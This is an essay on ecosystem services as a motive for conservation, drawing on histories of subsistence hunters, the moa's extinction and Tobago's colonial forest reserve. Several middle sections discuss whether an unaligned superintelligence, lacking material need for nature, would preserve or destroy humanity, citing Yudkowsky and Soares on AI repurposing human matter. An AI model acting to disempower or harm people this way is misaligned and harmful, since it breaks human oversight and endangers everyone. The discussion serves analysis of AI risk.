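# Ecosystem services as a human reason for preserving nature that AI would lack

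## What ecosystem services are and why an AI might not need them

Ecosystem services are the benefits that people get from working ecosystems. Forests supply timber and slow runoff that would otherwise flood the towns below them, wild insects pollinate crops, fish feed coastal villages, and living things maintain the air and soil that everyone uses. Conservationists often cite these benefits when they ask a government or a landowner to leave nature alone. Because this argument appeals to self-interest, a person with no fondness for swamps can still accept it as a reason to keep one.

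The ecosystem services argument for preserving a swamp has force only for someone who needs what the swamp supplies. An advanced artificial intelligence running on electricity and machinery might not eat, drink or breathe as people do, and it would then have one fewer reason than people have to preserve nature. How much that would matter depends on how much of nature people have preserved for this reason so far, which is mostly a historical question.

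### From Marsh to the Millennium Assessment

People recognized that they depend on nature long before the term "ecosystem services" existed. Plato remarked that clearing Attica's hills had left the springs drier and the soil eroded, as Xander Balwit, a writer and an editor at Asimov Press, recalls in an essay for The Latecomer. George Perkins Marsh, an American diplomat, developed the same idea in his 1864 book *Man and Nature*, which covers human effects on animals and plants, woods, waters and sands, according to the Public Domain Review's *George Perkins Marsh’s Man and Nature (1864)*. Marsh argued that earlier civilizations had fallen after damaging their land, and that his own could too. The US Forest Service's *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service* lists the book among the sources of the movement behind the law of March 3, 1891, which let the President set aside public land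 as forest reserves.

According to Balwit, the phrase "ecosystem services" first appeared in print in 1981, in a book on the disappearance of species. In *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services* (2016), the economist R. David Simpson gives an unflattering account of why it caught on. During the 1980s, conservation groups had tried to make wild land in poor tropical countries pay for itself through harvested products, drug discovery and tourism, but the income often fell short. Talk of services revived the same hope. In Simpson's experience, decision makers seldom began by asking how to secure the services their constituents relied on. More often, scientists who already wanted more conservation asked what might persuade decision makers. A much friendlier review, *Ecosystem services as a contested concept* (Schröter, van der Zanden and colleagues, 2014), agrees on this point, saying that many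 researchers who promote the concept also believe nature has intrinsic value (value for its own sake) and talk of services to reach people who do not. A public appeal to water or medicine is therefore rather weak evidence that those benefits motivated the people who made it.

In 1997 the ecologist Robert Costanza and his colleagues estimated that the whole biosphere's ecosystem services were worth $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, with an average of about $33 trillion. They took estimates of what certain kinds of ecosystem were worth in certain places and applied them to every area of similar ecosystem on Earth. An update for 2011 raised the figure to $125 trillion. Journalists and environmentalists welcomed the original estimate, but most economists who commented on it did not, and Simpson explains why. Decisions depend on marginal value, the value of one more unit, and the value of one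 more hectare of wetland depends on how many hectares there already are. Costanza's method instead multiplied a value from one place by the whole area. The economist Michael Toman called the result "a serious underestimate of infinity." Nobody could live without any ecosystem services, so no sensible price can be put on all of them together, and nobody ever has to decide whether to give them all up.

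The standard definition comes from the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for in 2000. Its *MA Conceptual Framework* (2005) divides services into four classes. Provisioning services are products such as food, fuel, fresh water and genetic resources. Regulating services include water purification, erosion control and the regulation of climate and disease. Cultural services are nonmaterial benefits such as recreation, beauty and spiritual enrichment. Supporting services, such as soil formation and plant growth, make all the others possible. Some researchers now prefer the phrase "nature's contributions to people" because it gives more room to different cultures and local knowledge, as Schewenius, Fetzer and colleagues explain in their chapter of *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025).

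### The trap in the definition

Counting cultural services as ecosystem services makes it harder to tell why people protect nature. Suppose a woman in Ohio gives money to save a whale she will never see. She gets satisfaction from having helped and from knowing that the whale exists. Davidson (2013), in *On the relation between ecosystem services, intrinsic value, existence value*, holds that both satisfactions benefit a human being and so can count as ecosystem services, and that only value to nature itself is excluded. On that reading, the woman has received a service, and so has nearly everyone else who has given a reason for protecting nature. The claim that people protect nature for its services then becomes true by definition, and no historical case could count against it.

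Schröter and colleagues report that the definition is loose partly because the Assessment kept it vague on purpose. They note that critics call the term a "catch-all" phrase, but defend the vagueness because it lets economists, ecologists and officials work together without first settling their philosophy. This is a fair defense of a term for use in committees. But the vagueness doesn't help explain motives, especially an AI's, because the term covers both physical needs and appreciation of nature, and an AI that doesn't need food may still find a forest interesting or beautiful.

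From here on, only material services count. These supply goods, such as food, timber and genes, or regulate conditions, such as water flow, pests and climate. Supporting services count through the goods and conditions they make possible. Beauty, recreation and spiritual meaning do not count, even where somebody makes money from them. For example, a hotel keeper beside a national park depends on the scenery for her income, but only because her guests pay to enjoy it. The *service motive* is the motive to protect nature because one needs its material services.

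The service motive is narrower than concern for instrumental value, which is the value a thing has as a means to something else, including a pleasant walk. But the motive does extend to some things nobody uses yet. Balwit quotes the mycologist Paul Stamets, who wants to save old-growth forests "as a matter of national defense" because the next penicillin may be growing in them. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping something because it may prove useful later. The motive is still material when the hoped-for use is material, as with a drug.

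### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the argument is short:

1. People refrain from destroying nature partly because they need its material services.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would not need those services.
3. So a superintelligence would lack that part of the restraint.

The conclusion is modest because it concerns the loss of only one check. The size of that loss depends on how much of wild nature's protection has come from the service motive, which the word "partly" in the first step leaves open. If the share were nine tenths, losing the motive would be alarming, but if it were one tenth, the argument could be sound and still not matter much. Even then, the other nine tenths would have come from motives such as affection, awe, religion and a sense of right, and an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its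 makers or humanity would want it to have, might lack these as well.

Not everybody accepts the second step. The scientist James Lovelock held nearly the opposite view, that intelligent machines would need a cool planet and so would have a stake in the life that keeps it cool. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) also starts from dependence. In it, researchers continue training language models on documented cases in which people and the biosphere sustain each other and, between them, the hardware an AI runs on. Their rules exclude anything about what the AI should do in return. They speculate that models trained this way would be more likely to favor preserving living systems when acting on their own. This training presupposes that the dependence is real. It may well be for present systems, whose power and repairs come from people who rely on the biosphere for food, but the argument above is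 about a machine that can maintain itself.

The first step is also complicated because people's needs lead them to destroy nature as well as protect it. They clear forests for food and timber. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment gives the common example of a country that converts forest to farmland to grow more food and loses clean water and flood control as a result. An AI that didn't need clean water wouldn't need wheat either, so it would lack one human reason to preserve forests and also one human reason to clear them. Which of these matters more depends on what else the AI wants land and materials for.

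### Would an AI keep people as people keep nature?

If AIs ever have the power over people that people now have over forests, some hope they would look after humanity much as conservationists look after wildlife. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to wipe people out if anyone builds it soon, respond to this hope in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main reply is that an AI would end up with strange and complicated desires of its own, which are unlikely to include a humanlike wish to preserve things. They call the human wish a "weird contingent drive", meaning that minds could easily have turned out without it.

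Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that an AI somehow acquired the drive to preserve nature anyway, and they note that people apply this drive unevenly. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity, and many would be glad if malaria-carrying mosquitoes went extinct. Botflies and screwworms eat their way out of living animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that many people, if they had the technology, would at least alter these insects to cause less pain. They conclude that the drive to preserve is mixed up with every other human value, and that an AI's version would be mixed up with the AI's values, so it might keep humans but remove loneliness, or music.

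The reply is consistent with this spotty drive having saved the panda, because it holds that such an AI would preserve what it liked, altered to its liking. A person might reasonably not want to be kept on those terms. Material need has no role in the reply. People do not rely on pandas for clean water, for example. If people have mainly conserved what they find appealing, as the panda and the earwig suggest, then the service motive was never a large part of conservation, and the argument in steps describes a small loss. But a handful of well-chosen species cannot establish that appeal has been the main motive.

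The same supplement discusses usefulness elsewhere, but there the question is whether an AI would need people. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* notes that after engines replaced most horses, a few remained useful and others had owners who loved them. It argues that people would likewise have to stay useful to a superintelligence or have it care about them in particular. It rules out usefulness because a superintelligence could get more from our matter and energy by rearranging them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds an example from chess, where a human and an AI together play better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

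*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a formal model to examine Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without them. In the model, AI systems sometimes fail, and people choose which ones to restore. Dependence can then favor behavior that benefits humans, "but not automatically". It does so only if people preferentially restore the systems that treat them well, and the effect weakens as AIs become able to restore themselves. So needing people is not enough to make machines treat them well unless doing so also makes the machines more likely to get what they need.

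Balwit reaches the same conclusion starting from nature, arguing that the services framework will probably become obsolete as technology advances. If laboratories synthesize every medicine, the monetary value of an old-growth forest collapses. Balwit quotes the researcher Lauren Holt, who observes that much environmental policy tacitly assumes that people depend on the biosphere. Being useful doesn't guarantee decent treatment in the meantime, either. Companies collect about 500,000 American horseshoe crabs a year and drain a third of their blood to test drugs and medical devices for toxins. They leave the rest so they can harvest the same animals again, but up to 30 percent die anyway. Balwit ends by asking how we would want AIs to value us once we are no longer useful to them.

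In *Why shouldn’t we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?* (2021), Holt argues that people who had freed themselves from the biosphere should still not damage it, partly because of risk and partly because an independently functioning biosphere has intrinsic value. A human civilization that no longer needed the biosphere could act on the second reason, and so could an AI if it happened to hold that view.

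### When need leads to restraint

Needing something does not by itself make anyone look after it. The Assessment found that people were degrading or unsustainably using 15 of the 24 services it examined, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarizes scientific reports. Those services included ocean fisheries and fresh water, which people need more than almost anything else. Need seems to restrain a decision-maker only if they know they depend on the service, have no cheap substitute, personally receive the benefit, and look far enough ahead to count the loss.

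It is hard to know how people depend on nature, and they may depend on a wetland for years without realizing it. Marsh had to write a long book to persuade his readers that woods and waters were connected. Even now, according to Simpson, most of the nearly 400 studies in a survey of research on water-related services established no link between the state of the environment and human welfare.

When an ecosystem stops providing a benefit, people with money can buy a substitute. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment notes that when fishing fleets exhausted one stock they moved to another, so wealthy customers kept eating fish while villagers on the depleted coast lost their source of protein. Future losses look similarly uneven. Schewenius and colleagues cite an estimate that continued loss of nature, with a possible widespread collapse of ecosystems, would cost 2.3 percent of the world's yearly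 output, and up to 10 percent in poorer countries by 2030. The people with the most power over the fleets and forests would often be the least affected.

Even when a decision-maker knows all this, the benefits of preserving an ecosystem may go mostly to other people. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives figures for a mangrove, a forest of salt-tolerant trees along a tropical shore. Its user makes a private profit of $584 a hectare by leaving it standing and $1,220 by converting it to another use. A standing hectare is worth $12,392 to society as a whole, but the user receives only a small part of that and so has a financial reason to convert it.

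The harm from clearing land and overfishing tends to appear long after the profits. GreenFacts says the full harm from past transformation of ecosystems is only now becoming apparent. Many of the people who gained from it have died.

### An invented forest

A made-up example shows how much each condition can matter. A forest has 1,000 hectares, and its owner gains $200 a year from each hectare cleared. The hectares kept supply clean water. The first adds $1,000 a year in value, and the amount added by each further hectare falls linearly, reaching zero for the last.

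An owner who receives all of the benefit will preserve hectares as long as the next one's water is worth more than the $200 from clearing it. The water from hectare *h* is worth 1,000 − *h* dollars, which falls to $200 at *h* = 800, so the owner keeps 800 hectares and clears 200. The 800 provide $480,000 of the whole forest's $500,000 of water. The last 200 would add only $20,000, while clearing them earns $40,000. The owner's need for water, even when complete and fully understood, is therefore not enough reason to protect a fifth of this forest.

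If a filtration plant cuts the value of the forest's water to a quarter, the first hectare is worth $250 a year and the 200th is worth $200, which is what clearing it would earn, so the owner keeps 200 hectares. Without the plant, if the owner receives only a fifth of the benefit, the first hectare is worth $200 to him and every later one less, so he keeps none. Clearing the forest earns him $200,000 a year, while everyone together loses water worth $500,000.

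| Who decides | Yearly worth of the first hectare's water to the decider | Hectares kept |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who receives all the benefit | $1,000 | 800 |
| The same owner with a cheap substitute | $250 | 200 |
| Owner who receives a fifth of the benefit | $200 | 0 |
| Agent with no need of water | $0 | 0 |
| Agent with no need, where clearing costs more than it yields | $0 | 1,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to the other two conditions. An owner who does not know that the forest supplies the water values the water at zero and clears everything. An owner who does know also clears everything if the water would not fail until twenty years after clearing and he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, because $1,000 then is worth about $149 to him today.

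An agent that doesn't need ecosystem services behaves exactly like an owner who has a perfect, free substitute for them. Human history is therefore relevant to AI, because people have often acquired substitutes and we can look at what they did next. The last row of the table shows that if clearing costs more than it yields, the agent with no need leaves all 1,000 hectares standing, 200 more than the owner who depends on them. An indifferent agent has no reason to clear a forest unless it gains by doing so. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would have better uses for our matter and energy, they are in effect claiming that it would gain from clearing nearly everywhere.

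Real ecosystem services rarely grow in proportion to the area preserved. Simpson considers strips of vegetation that filter pollution out of runoff before it reaches a stream. If the first 40 feet remove three quarters of the pollution, and each further 40 feet remove three quarters of what remains, then less than a thousandth is left after 200 feet. A narrow strip is therefore enough when the vegetation filters well, and some artificial alternative is better when it filters poorly. Simpson concludes that services can justify some conservation but seldom a lot. In *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* (2008), the philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that some services, including the climate system, are too "lumpy" to price by the unit. They have no next hectare to value, so the invented forest is a poor guide to them.

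The land that people keep for ecosystem services also need not be very wild. Ridder (2008), in *Questioning the ecosystem services argument for biodiversity conservation*, points out that most services can come from any group of species that meets some basic functional criteria, so a plantation may hold the soil on a hillside about as well as an ancient wood. Morrow (2023), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, adds that a species can go extinct without changing any local ecosystem that people rely on, and she finds that appealing to option value is not a much stronger argument. Schröter and colleagues answer such criticism by citing growing evidence that diverse ecosystems sustain more processes in more places and for longer, though they acknowledge that the data for some services are still insufficient.

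### Three tests for the historical cases

The size of the "part" in the first step of the argument is something one can look for in the record. Each episode of protection, or of failure to protect, raises the same three questions:

1. Did the decision turn on a material need?
2. How much wild nature did that need cover?
3. What happened when the need ended or a substitute came?

The first test requires some sign that the people who decided would have decided otherwise without the need, not just that a benefit existed or that somebody mentioned it in a speech. The second test allows for a need that was real but protected only a narrow strip, or a few useful species, while everything around them was lost. The third comes closest to the situation of an AI. It covers episodes such as the decline in demand for whale oil, as well as decoupling more generally, in which human welfare grows while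 its dependence or pressure on ecosystems falls. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who stop needing a forest keep whatever else they felt about it, some of which may have developed during the centuries when they did need it, and an AI that had never needed the forest would not have that history.

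## Hunters who lived on wild game

If needing nature makes people careful with it, the most careful people should be those who live on wild animals. Low (1994) lists as conventional wisdom the assumption that pre-industrial societies conserved their ecosystems better than we do because they depended on them so directly. In 1991 Kent Redford gave this idea its lasting name, the "ecologically noble savage", and declared it a myth. Defenders of the idea point to Indigenous peoples' beliefs about animals, their detailed knowledge of the land, and the many species that survive in their homelands.

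### Game that survives without restraint

Hunters who never deliberately spare an animal can still live beside game for centuries if they are too few, or their weapons too weak, to make much difference. Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, therefore call a practice conservation only if it prevents or reduces the depletion of a resource, the loss of a species or damage to a habitat, and is designed to do so. The design need not be conscious. A custom would count if it had spread because the groups that kept it outlasted those that didn't, even if everyone who followed it was only trying to please a spirit.

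The !Kung San of southern Africa show why the second test matters. They killed less than 1 percent, by weight, of the large grazing animals around them, though they could have taken 10 to 20 percent without depleting the herds. Smith and Wishnie think the more likely reason is that hunting with !Kung weapons brought in too little meat per hour to be worth doing more often. Some anthropologists had supposed that the !Kung were holding back to protect the game.

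Moving camp can also look like restraint. A hunter who wants the most meat for his time will leave a valley once he could do better elsewhere, even counting the walk. He usually leaves well before he has killed everything there, so the game recovers. But if game is scarce in every valley, he has less reason to leave, so he stays longer and depletes each one further, just when the animals most need a chance to recover.

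Reverence for animals does not always lead people to conserve them either. Smith and Wishnie cite historical evidence that the northern Algonquian peoples of Canada, before Europeans influenced their customs, thought of game as inexhaustible. They believed that animals' souls returned in new bodies if hunters treated the remains with respect, so the way to have plenty of game was to kill many animals and eat them properly. Some hunters held that refusing an animal that offered itself would insult it and spoil their luck. These people depended on game about as heavily as anyone can. Need should restrain people under four conditions: they know of their dependence, have no cheap substitute, receive the benefit themselves and look far enough ahead. The Algonquian hunters lacked an important part of the first condition, because they did not believe that killing animals left fewer of them.

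### The Piro and the vulnerable monkeys

The anthropologist Michael Alvard tested the idea among the Piro, who farm, fish and hunt in the rainforest of southeastern Peru. Alvard (1993), *Testing the “ecologically noble savage” hypothesis*, compared two predictions. Hunters who conserve should pass up species that are easy to wipe out, even if they go without a meal. Foraging theory, which comes from ecology, instead predicts that hunters will take whatever brings in the most food for their time.

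According to foraging theory, a hunter who meets an animal compares the energy he would get per hour of chasing and preparing it with his average hourly return for the whole trip, including time spent searching. If the animal beats the average, he goes after it. *Hunting Optimally*, a review of research on the subject, gives the example of the Aché of Paraguay, whose cutoff was about 870 calories an hour. Observers never saw them harvest any of the foods that fell below it.

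The animal's rarity does not affect this comparison, because the hunter has already finished searching when he meets it. The last spider monkey in a forest is as worth shooting as one of a hundred. When the best game becomes scarce, other species suffer too, because the hunter's average return falls and animals he used to ignore become worth chasing.

The Piro hunted as foraging theory predicts, and Alvard found no restraint toward the species most vulnerable to overhunting. They also did not choose prey by age and sex in a way that would spare the breeding stock. According to *Hunting Optimally*, they did not target old males, whose deaths would harm the population least, and would pursue any adult of breeding age.

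*Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the Neotropics* (Alvard, 1995) then compared the Piro village of Diamante with Yomiwato, a village of the neighboring Machiguenga people. Alvard and two colleagues followed 95 hunts on foot and regularly asked a sample of households what they had killed. The Piro got most of their meat with shotguns, while the Machiguenga, who lived in a national park that banned guns, used bows.

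| | Diamante (Piro) | Yomiwato (Machiguenga) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 247 | 99 |
| Yearly population growth | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Wild meat per consumer per day | 247 g | 244 g |
| Wild meat for the whole village per day | 53 kg | 20.7 kg |

A shotgun brought in about four times as much meat per hour as a bow, yet the two villages took almost the same amount per person. The Piro apparently used the gun mainly to save time. Large monkeys were much more common around Yomiwato than around Diamante, where spider monkeys and howlers were close to local extinction. Alvard attributed the difference to Diamante's larger population. He thought the Machiguenga were too few to overhunt, so he did not credit them with restraint. Nor did he consider the Piro wasteful, because they stopped hunting when they had enough. He doubted that any hunter with a growing family would kill fewer animals than the family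 needed.

Several of the four conditions were weak at Diamante. The Piro caught a greater weight of fish than they ate of game, so they had a partial substitute for monkeys. Smith and Wishnie argue that large, mobile game is generally hard to conserve because a hunter who spares an animal can't be sure of getting it later. They also expect fast population growth to make people value food now over food later, and Diamante was growing fast.

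### The moa

Surovell (2026) notes in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* that human arrival is linked to the loss of large animals around the world, but that how much of the loss was due to hunting is still disputed. New Zealand is one of the clearer cases. Its moa were nine species of flightless bird, the smallest weighing 20 to 50 kilograms and the largest over 200. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported an estimate that 500,000 to 2.5 million moa lived there before people arrived.

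Polynesian settlers, probably fewer than 400, arrived in New Zealand around 1280, according to Wehi, Cox and colleagues' *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* (2018). Perry and colleagues, in *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, estimate that people stopped hunting moa about 150 years after settlement, when too few remained to be worth pursuing, and that the last moa died about 50 years later. The exact date of extinction is uncertain. Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014) gives 1425 as a probable limit, while *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating, reports that moa had disappeared from the North Island by the mid-1400s and from the South Island soon after.

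Light hunting was enough to wipe out the moa. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, modeled six moa species against the fossil record and found that people probably killed only 4 to 6 percent of the birds each year, along with 2.5 to 12 percent of the eggs. Since about 19 birds in 20 survived the year, a hunter might not have guessed that he was exterminating them. To save the moa, the settlers would have had to take no more than 1 percent a year and leave at least half the country unhunted.

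If there were half a million moa, a 1 percent limit would have allowed roughly 5,000 birds a year, or at least a dozen for each founder. The early settlers could therefore have eaten a lot of moa within the limit, but their descendants would have had to go without meat while moa were still common, and trust every other settlement to do the same. They would have needed to know how slowly the birds bred, to look generations ahead and to keep the benefit of the birds they spared, and they probably met none of these conditions.

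Sean Tomlinson, who led the modeling, says in the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025) that no-hunting zones on this scale would have been extremely difficult to set up, partly because the settlers relied on wild food. They killed moa because they needed them, so their need made the hunting harder to stop instead of keeping it in check.

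The Māori noticed the loss of the moa. Wehi and colleagues studied 657 traditional sayings about animals and dated one, "Dead as the moa", to between 1500 and 1650. Later sayings more often connect causes with effects, which fits the idea that people learned from the extinction. But the researchers also expected to find explicit rules for managing wildlife and found none.

### Taboos, seasons and chiefs

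Many societies had rules that limited what people could take. *Hunting Optimally* reports that hunters regularly pass up profitable animals because of a taboo or religious belief, though sometimes only because the meat tastes bad. The Kayapó of Brazil leave part of the honey in a wild hive for a deity who, they say, encourages the bees to return. Smith and Wishnie grant that this might help the bees, but the Kayapó reach the hive by felling the tree, which leaves the nest open to predators.

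Closed seasons are ambiguous in a similar way. The Cheyenne appointed camp police for the summer bison hunt. If a man started early, the police beat him and destroyed his equipment. This limit was strict and well enforced, but it probably increased the kill, because it stopped one man from scattering the herd before the others could reach it.

Other rules look much more like conservation. Several peoples of the northwest Amazon leave the forest standing on riverbanks they could farm, apparently because it feeds the fish they eat. They seem to know what they depend on, and to value future catches enough to give up farmland now. In British Columbia, Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en groups defended their own hunting grounds, and their chiefs controlled the killing of mountain goats, which breed slowly and do not wander far. The traditional economy had no good substitute for goat wool, and in a local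 myth, hunters who slaughter the goats suffer the goats' revenge. All four conditions appear to hold here. Māori communities have harvested young sooty shearwaters, a seabird, for several centuries under rules that each generation teaches the next, with chiefs largely in charge. Wehi and colleagues cite this as evidence of stewardship that is not reflected in the sayings.

It is hard to tell how common such rules were. Smith and Wishnie cite a survey of 122 cases from the anthropological record, of which only 5 percent contained even a statement that people held back when harvesting. They conclude that deliberate conservation is rare, especially for large game, and that most good examples involve plants or habitats. But they concede that almost none of the promising cases have enough data to show whether the rule worked. Some effective rules have probably gone unnoticed because the records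 are so sparse.

### Who gets the animal that is spared

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did the best-known work on why some communities manage a shared resource well. She was answering Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" argument, in which each herder keeps adding animals to a shared pasture because he gets all the profit from them and bears only a fraction of the damage.

The same logic applies to a goat. Suppose a goat spared this year becomes two by next year. A hunter with sole rights to the mountain can give up one goat now for two later. If ten hunters share the mountain and each is equally likely to shoot the two goats, a hunter who spares the goat gives up one now for an expected fifth of a goat later. He does better by shooting it now, even if he needs goats desperately and understands exactly how they breed.

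Drawing on Ostrom and others, Smith and Wishnie explain that Hardin mistakenly treated land that a community owns together as if it were open to everyone. Researchers have documented dozens of communities that managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation systems, some for a very long time. These communities typically controlled who could use the resource, set rules for the harvest, watched for cheating and punished it. Nearly all of them used monitoring and punishment, and Smith and Wishnie take this as a sign of self-interest, since people who cared only about the common good would not need policing.

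Need therefore did motivate restraint in these communities, but only where people could secure the benefit for themselves. The arrangements tend to fail when a group grows too large for informal policing, or when a government or company takes control of the resource. Villagers then have little reason to leave trees standing for outsiders to cut. Smith and Wishnie also list adequate substitutes among the conditions that make conservation less likely, so they would not expect such restraint to outlast the need.

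### How much nature the rules kept

The abundance of wildlife in many Indigenous territories may not result from deliberate conservation. Yomiwato had more monkeys than Diamante, but the Machiguenga there also had a smaller population and a park that kept commerce out, so the difference isn't good evidence of better rules. Some of the diversity is a side effect of farming. The Ka'apor of Brazil clear small plots and later abandon them, and the regrowth holds as many tree species as old forest, though different ones. They don't plan this, and animals bring in most of the plants.

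*Hunting Optimally* collects more recent comparisons of hunting, which do not consistently favor Indigenous communities either. In French Guiana, researchers detected no effect of hunters' ethnic background on how they exploited monkeys. A 2018 study in Peru found that Indigenous communities took more animals, and more kinds of animals, than settlers did.

Indigenous control can still help protect nature. Smith and Wishnie observe that people in small societies try to keep outsiders from exploiting their homelands, and a community that keeps loggers out may save far more forest than its own hunters affect. Part of its motive is material, since its members live off the land, but they are usually attached to it for other reasons as well. Smith and Wishnie insist that land rights should not depend on whether a community conserves nature, because other people don't have to prove they are conservationists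 to keep their property.

Tikopia, a small Pacific island, is one of the best-documented cases of people living within their limits. Its inhabitants could not easily escape a shortage. They restricted their numbers through celibacy, contraception, abortion, infanticide and forced emigration, and their chiefs controlled fishing on the reef. They kept their consumption sustainable for many centuries. But the first settlers had already cleared much of the forest and wiped out at least six species of bird, and on land their descendants mostly looked after an orchard. Fruit and nut trees, with yams beneath them, came to cover nearly the whole island.

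## Tobago's forest reserve, kept to bring rain

Tobago, a Caribbean island, has one of the oldest legal forest reserves in the world. The reserve runs along the Main Ridge, a line of hills in the northeast. British officials set it aside in the 1760s while they were dividing most of the island into plantations, and their main stated reason was that forests bring rain, which sugar cane needs.

On Tikopia, the chiefs who controlled fishing ate from the same reef as everyone else, but the officials who planned Tobago's reserve worked in London and would not have gone thirsty if the island dried up. They wanted Tobago to make money, though, and they knew from Barbados what could happen to a sugar island without trees.

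### The warning from Barbados

English settlers had cleared Barbados for sugar in the mid-1600s. According to Richard Grove's *Green imperialism* (1995), only one woodland was left after 1665, and a 1667 report described planters sending to England for wood to boil their sugar because they had none. Barbadians also sailed to Tobago to cut cedar and other timber. Soil washed off the bare land, and an account from 1750 also described landslips.

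Planters could import wood, but not soil or rain. Barbados was becoming less productive, and some people blamed the loss of its forests. The historian Rita Pemberton explains in *The rainforest, hunters and Tobago's folklore* that this helped scientists persuade the British government to preserve forest. In 1763, at the end of the Seven Years' War, Britain acquired Tobago, St Vincent, Grenada and Dominica. Tobago was still almost entirely forest, so officials could decide what to keep before anyone cleared it.

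### From a sunflower to a forest reserve

Much of the scientific case went back to Stephen Hales, an English clergyman who measured how plants take up and give off water. In the summer of 1724 he covered the pot of a large sunflower with a sheet of lead, so that little water could escape from the soil, and weighed the potted plant morning and evening on fifteen days. The plant gave off an average of 1 pound 4 ounces of water in a twelve-hour day. A forest has many more leaves than a sunflower, so it must give off far more water.

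Grove uses the term "desiccationism" for the theory that felling forests dries the climate. The theory also assumes that damp air from the trees forms or attracts clouds, and that those clouds drop their rain nearby. Hales could not test either assumption with his scales. Grove traces the fear that people can change the climate back to Theophrastus in ancient Greece. The newer version drew on the French botanist Henri-Louis Duhamel du Monceau, who relied heavily on Hales in his writing about trees.

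Grove gives Soame Jenyns most of the credit for turning the theory into policy. Jenyns was a member of Parliament who sat on the Board of Trade, which planned the new colonies. He never visited the West Indies, but he was a friend of Hales, planted long avenues of lime trees on his own estate, and came from a family that had made its fortune draining the English fens. In 1761 he joined the Society of Arts in London, which Hales had helped to found and which gave prizes for planting trees. Grove's account is plausible, but he infers it largely from friendships and membership lists, and he writes only that Jenyns "appears to have been" the key figure.

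### 1764, 1765 or 1776

Tobago celebrated the reserve's 250th anniversary in 2026, counting from an ordinance of April 1776. According to Global Voices' *Two-and-a-half centuries of rainforest protection in Tobago* (2026), the ordinance gave its purpose as "attracting frequent showers of rain", on which the fertility of the land entirely depended. TTT's *Motion calls for protection of Tobago’s Main Ridge Forest Reserve* dates the ordinance to April 30, but Pemberton dates it to April 13.

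Grove traces the reserve to orders more than a decade older.

| Date | Order | Reasons for keeping woods |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 1764 | Proclamation on settling the new islands | To "preserve the seasons", meaning the regular rains, and to supply timber for public services |
| January 19, 1765 | Ordinance issued on Barbados | To build and repair forts and public buildings, and to prevent drought |
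| February 1765 | Instructions to the surveyors on Tobago | To supply timber for building, and to preserve the seasons |

Grove also mentions an act that Tobago's assembly passed in April 1776, but in his account the settlers were trying to limit the Crown's power to set land aside as forest, and the Board of Trade demanded the act's repeal in 1777. Either the assembly passed two laws about the forest that month, or the law Tobago celebrates was meant to weaken the reserve.

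In either case the reserve must be older than 1776, because settlers already resented it by then. Pemberton (1995) dates it to the survey of 1764, and BirdLife International to 1765. Global Voices credits Jenyns with getting the ordinance through Parliament eleven years after someone first proposed it. That is the gap between 1765 and 1776, so the story of a long campaign may have arisen to connect the two dates. John Byres also published his survey in 1776, in *Plan of the Island of Tobago*, and a map based on the survey marks the woods along the ridge as reserved for rain.

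### Whose rain it was

The planters, a tiny minority, stood to gain most from the rain. In 1780 Tobago had 474 white and 10,549 Black inhabitants, according to the West India Committee's *Historical Sketches* (2024). Most of the Black inhabitants were enslaved. A drought would have hurt them too, but the officials were trying to protect the sugar crop, and the people who cut the cane had no say and no share of the profit.

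Many planters still disliked the reserve. Grove says that some thought it far too large, and that the hills held valuable timber such as fustic, a source of yellow dye. A planter who felled a hundred acres of the ridge would keep all the money from the timber, while every estate on the island would share any loss of rain. The government could plan for the longer term because the Crown claimed the whole island and had not yet sold it, so no planter had to give up land he owned when officials drew the boundary.

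The officials also wanted timber for public works, and Grove argues that colonial governments used forest reserves to claim territory and control the people in it. On Tobago, according to a preamble in the Laws of Trinidad and Tobago's *Three Chains (Tobago)*, the commissioners kept a strip about 200 feet wide around the whole coast for forts. Still, all three early orders mention rain or drought, which a need for timber would not explain. Because the orders were practical directions for dividing up land, they are better evidence of a motive than a speech meant to win over the public.

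Despite needing rain, they were not cautious about forests in general. *A Proclamation*, issued by the Crown and published in The London Gazette in March 1764, required anyone who bought uncleared land to clear a twentieth of it each year until half was bare, or pay £5 a year for every acre short. A buyer of 300 acres therefore had to clear 15 acres a year for ten years. By 1780 planters had cleared 23,935 acres, almost a third of the island.

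The first plan would have kept some uncut forest in every parish, but William Young, the commissioner in charge of settling the islands, told the surveyors to put the reserves in the hills, where they would take up little good cane land. He shared a common belief that tropical woods were unhealthy, and he would have preferred to get rid of them. Grove gives the main reserve forty square miles, which looks too high, because Pemberton says that the British sold about 57,000 acres. That would leave roughly 17,000 acres, or 27 square miles, for the forest, the towns, the forts and everything else. On those figures the reserve covered less than a quarter of Tobago.

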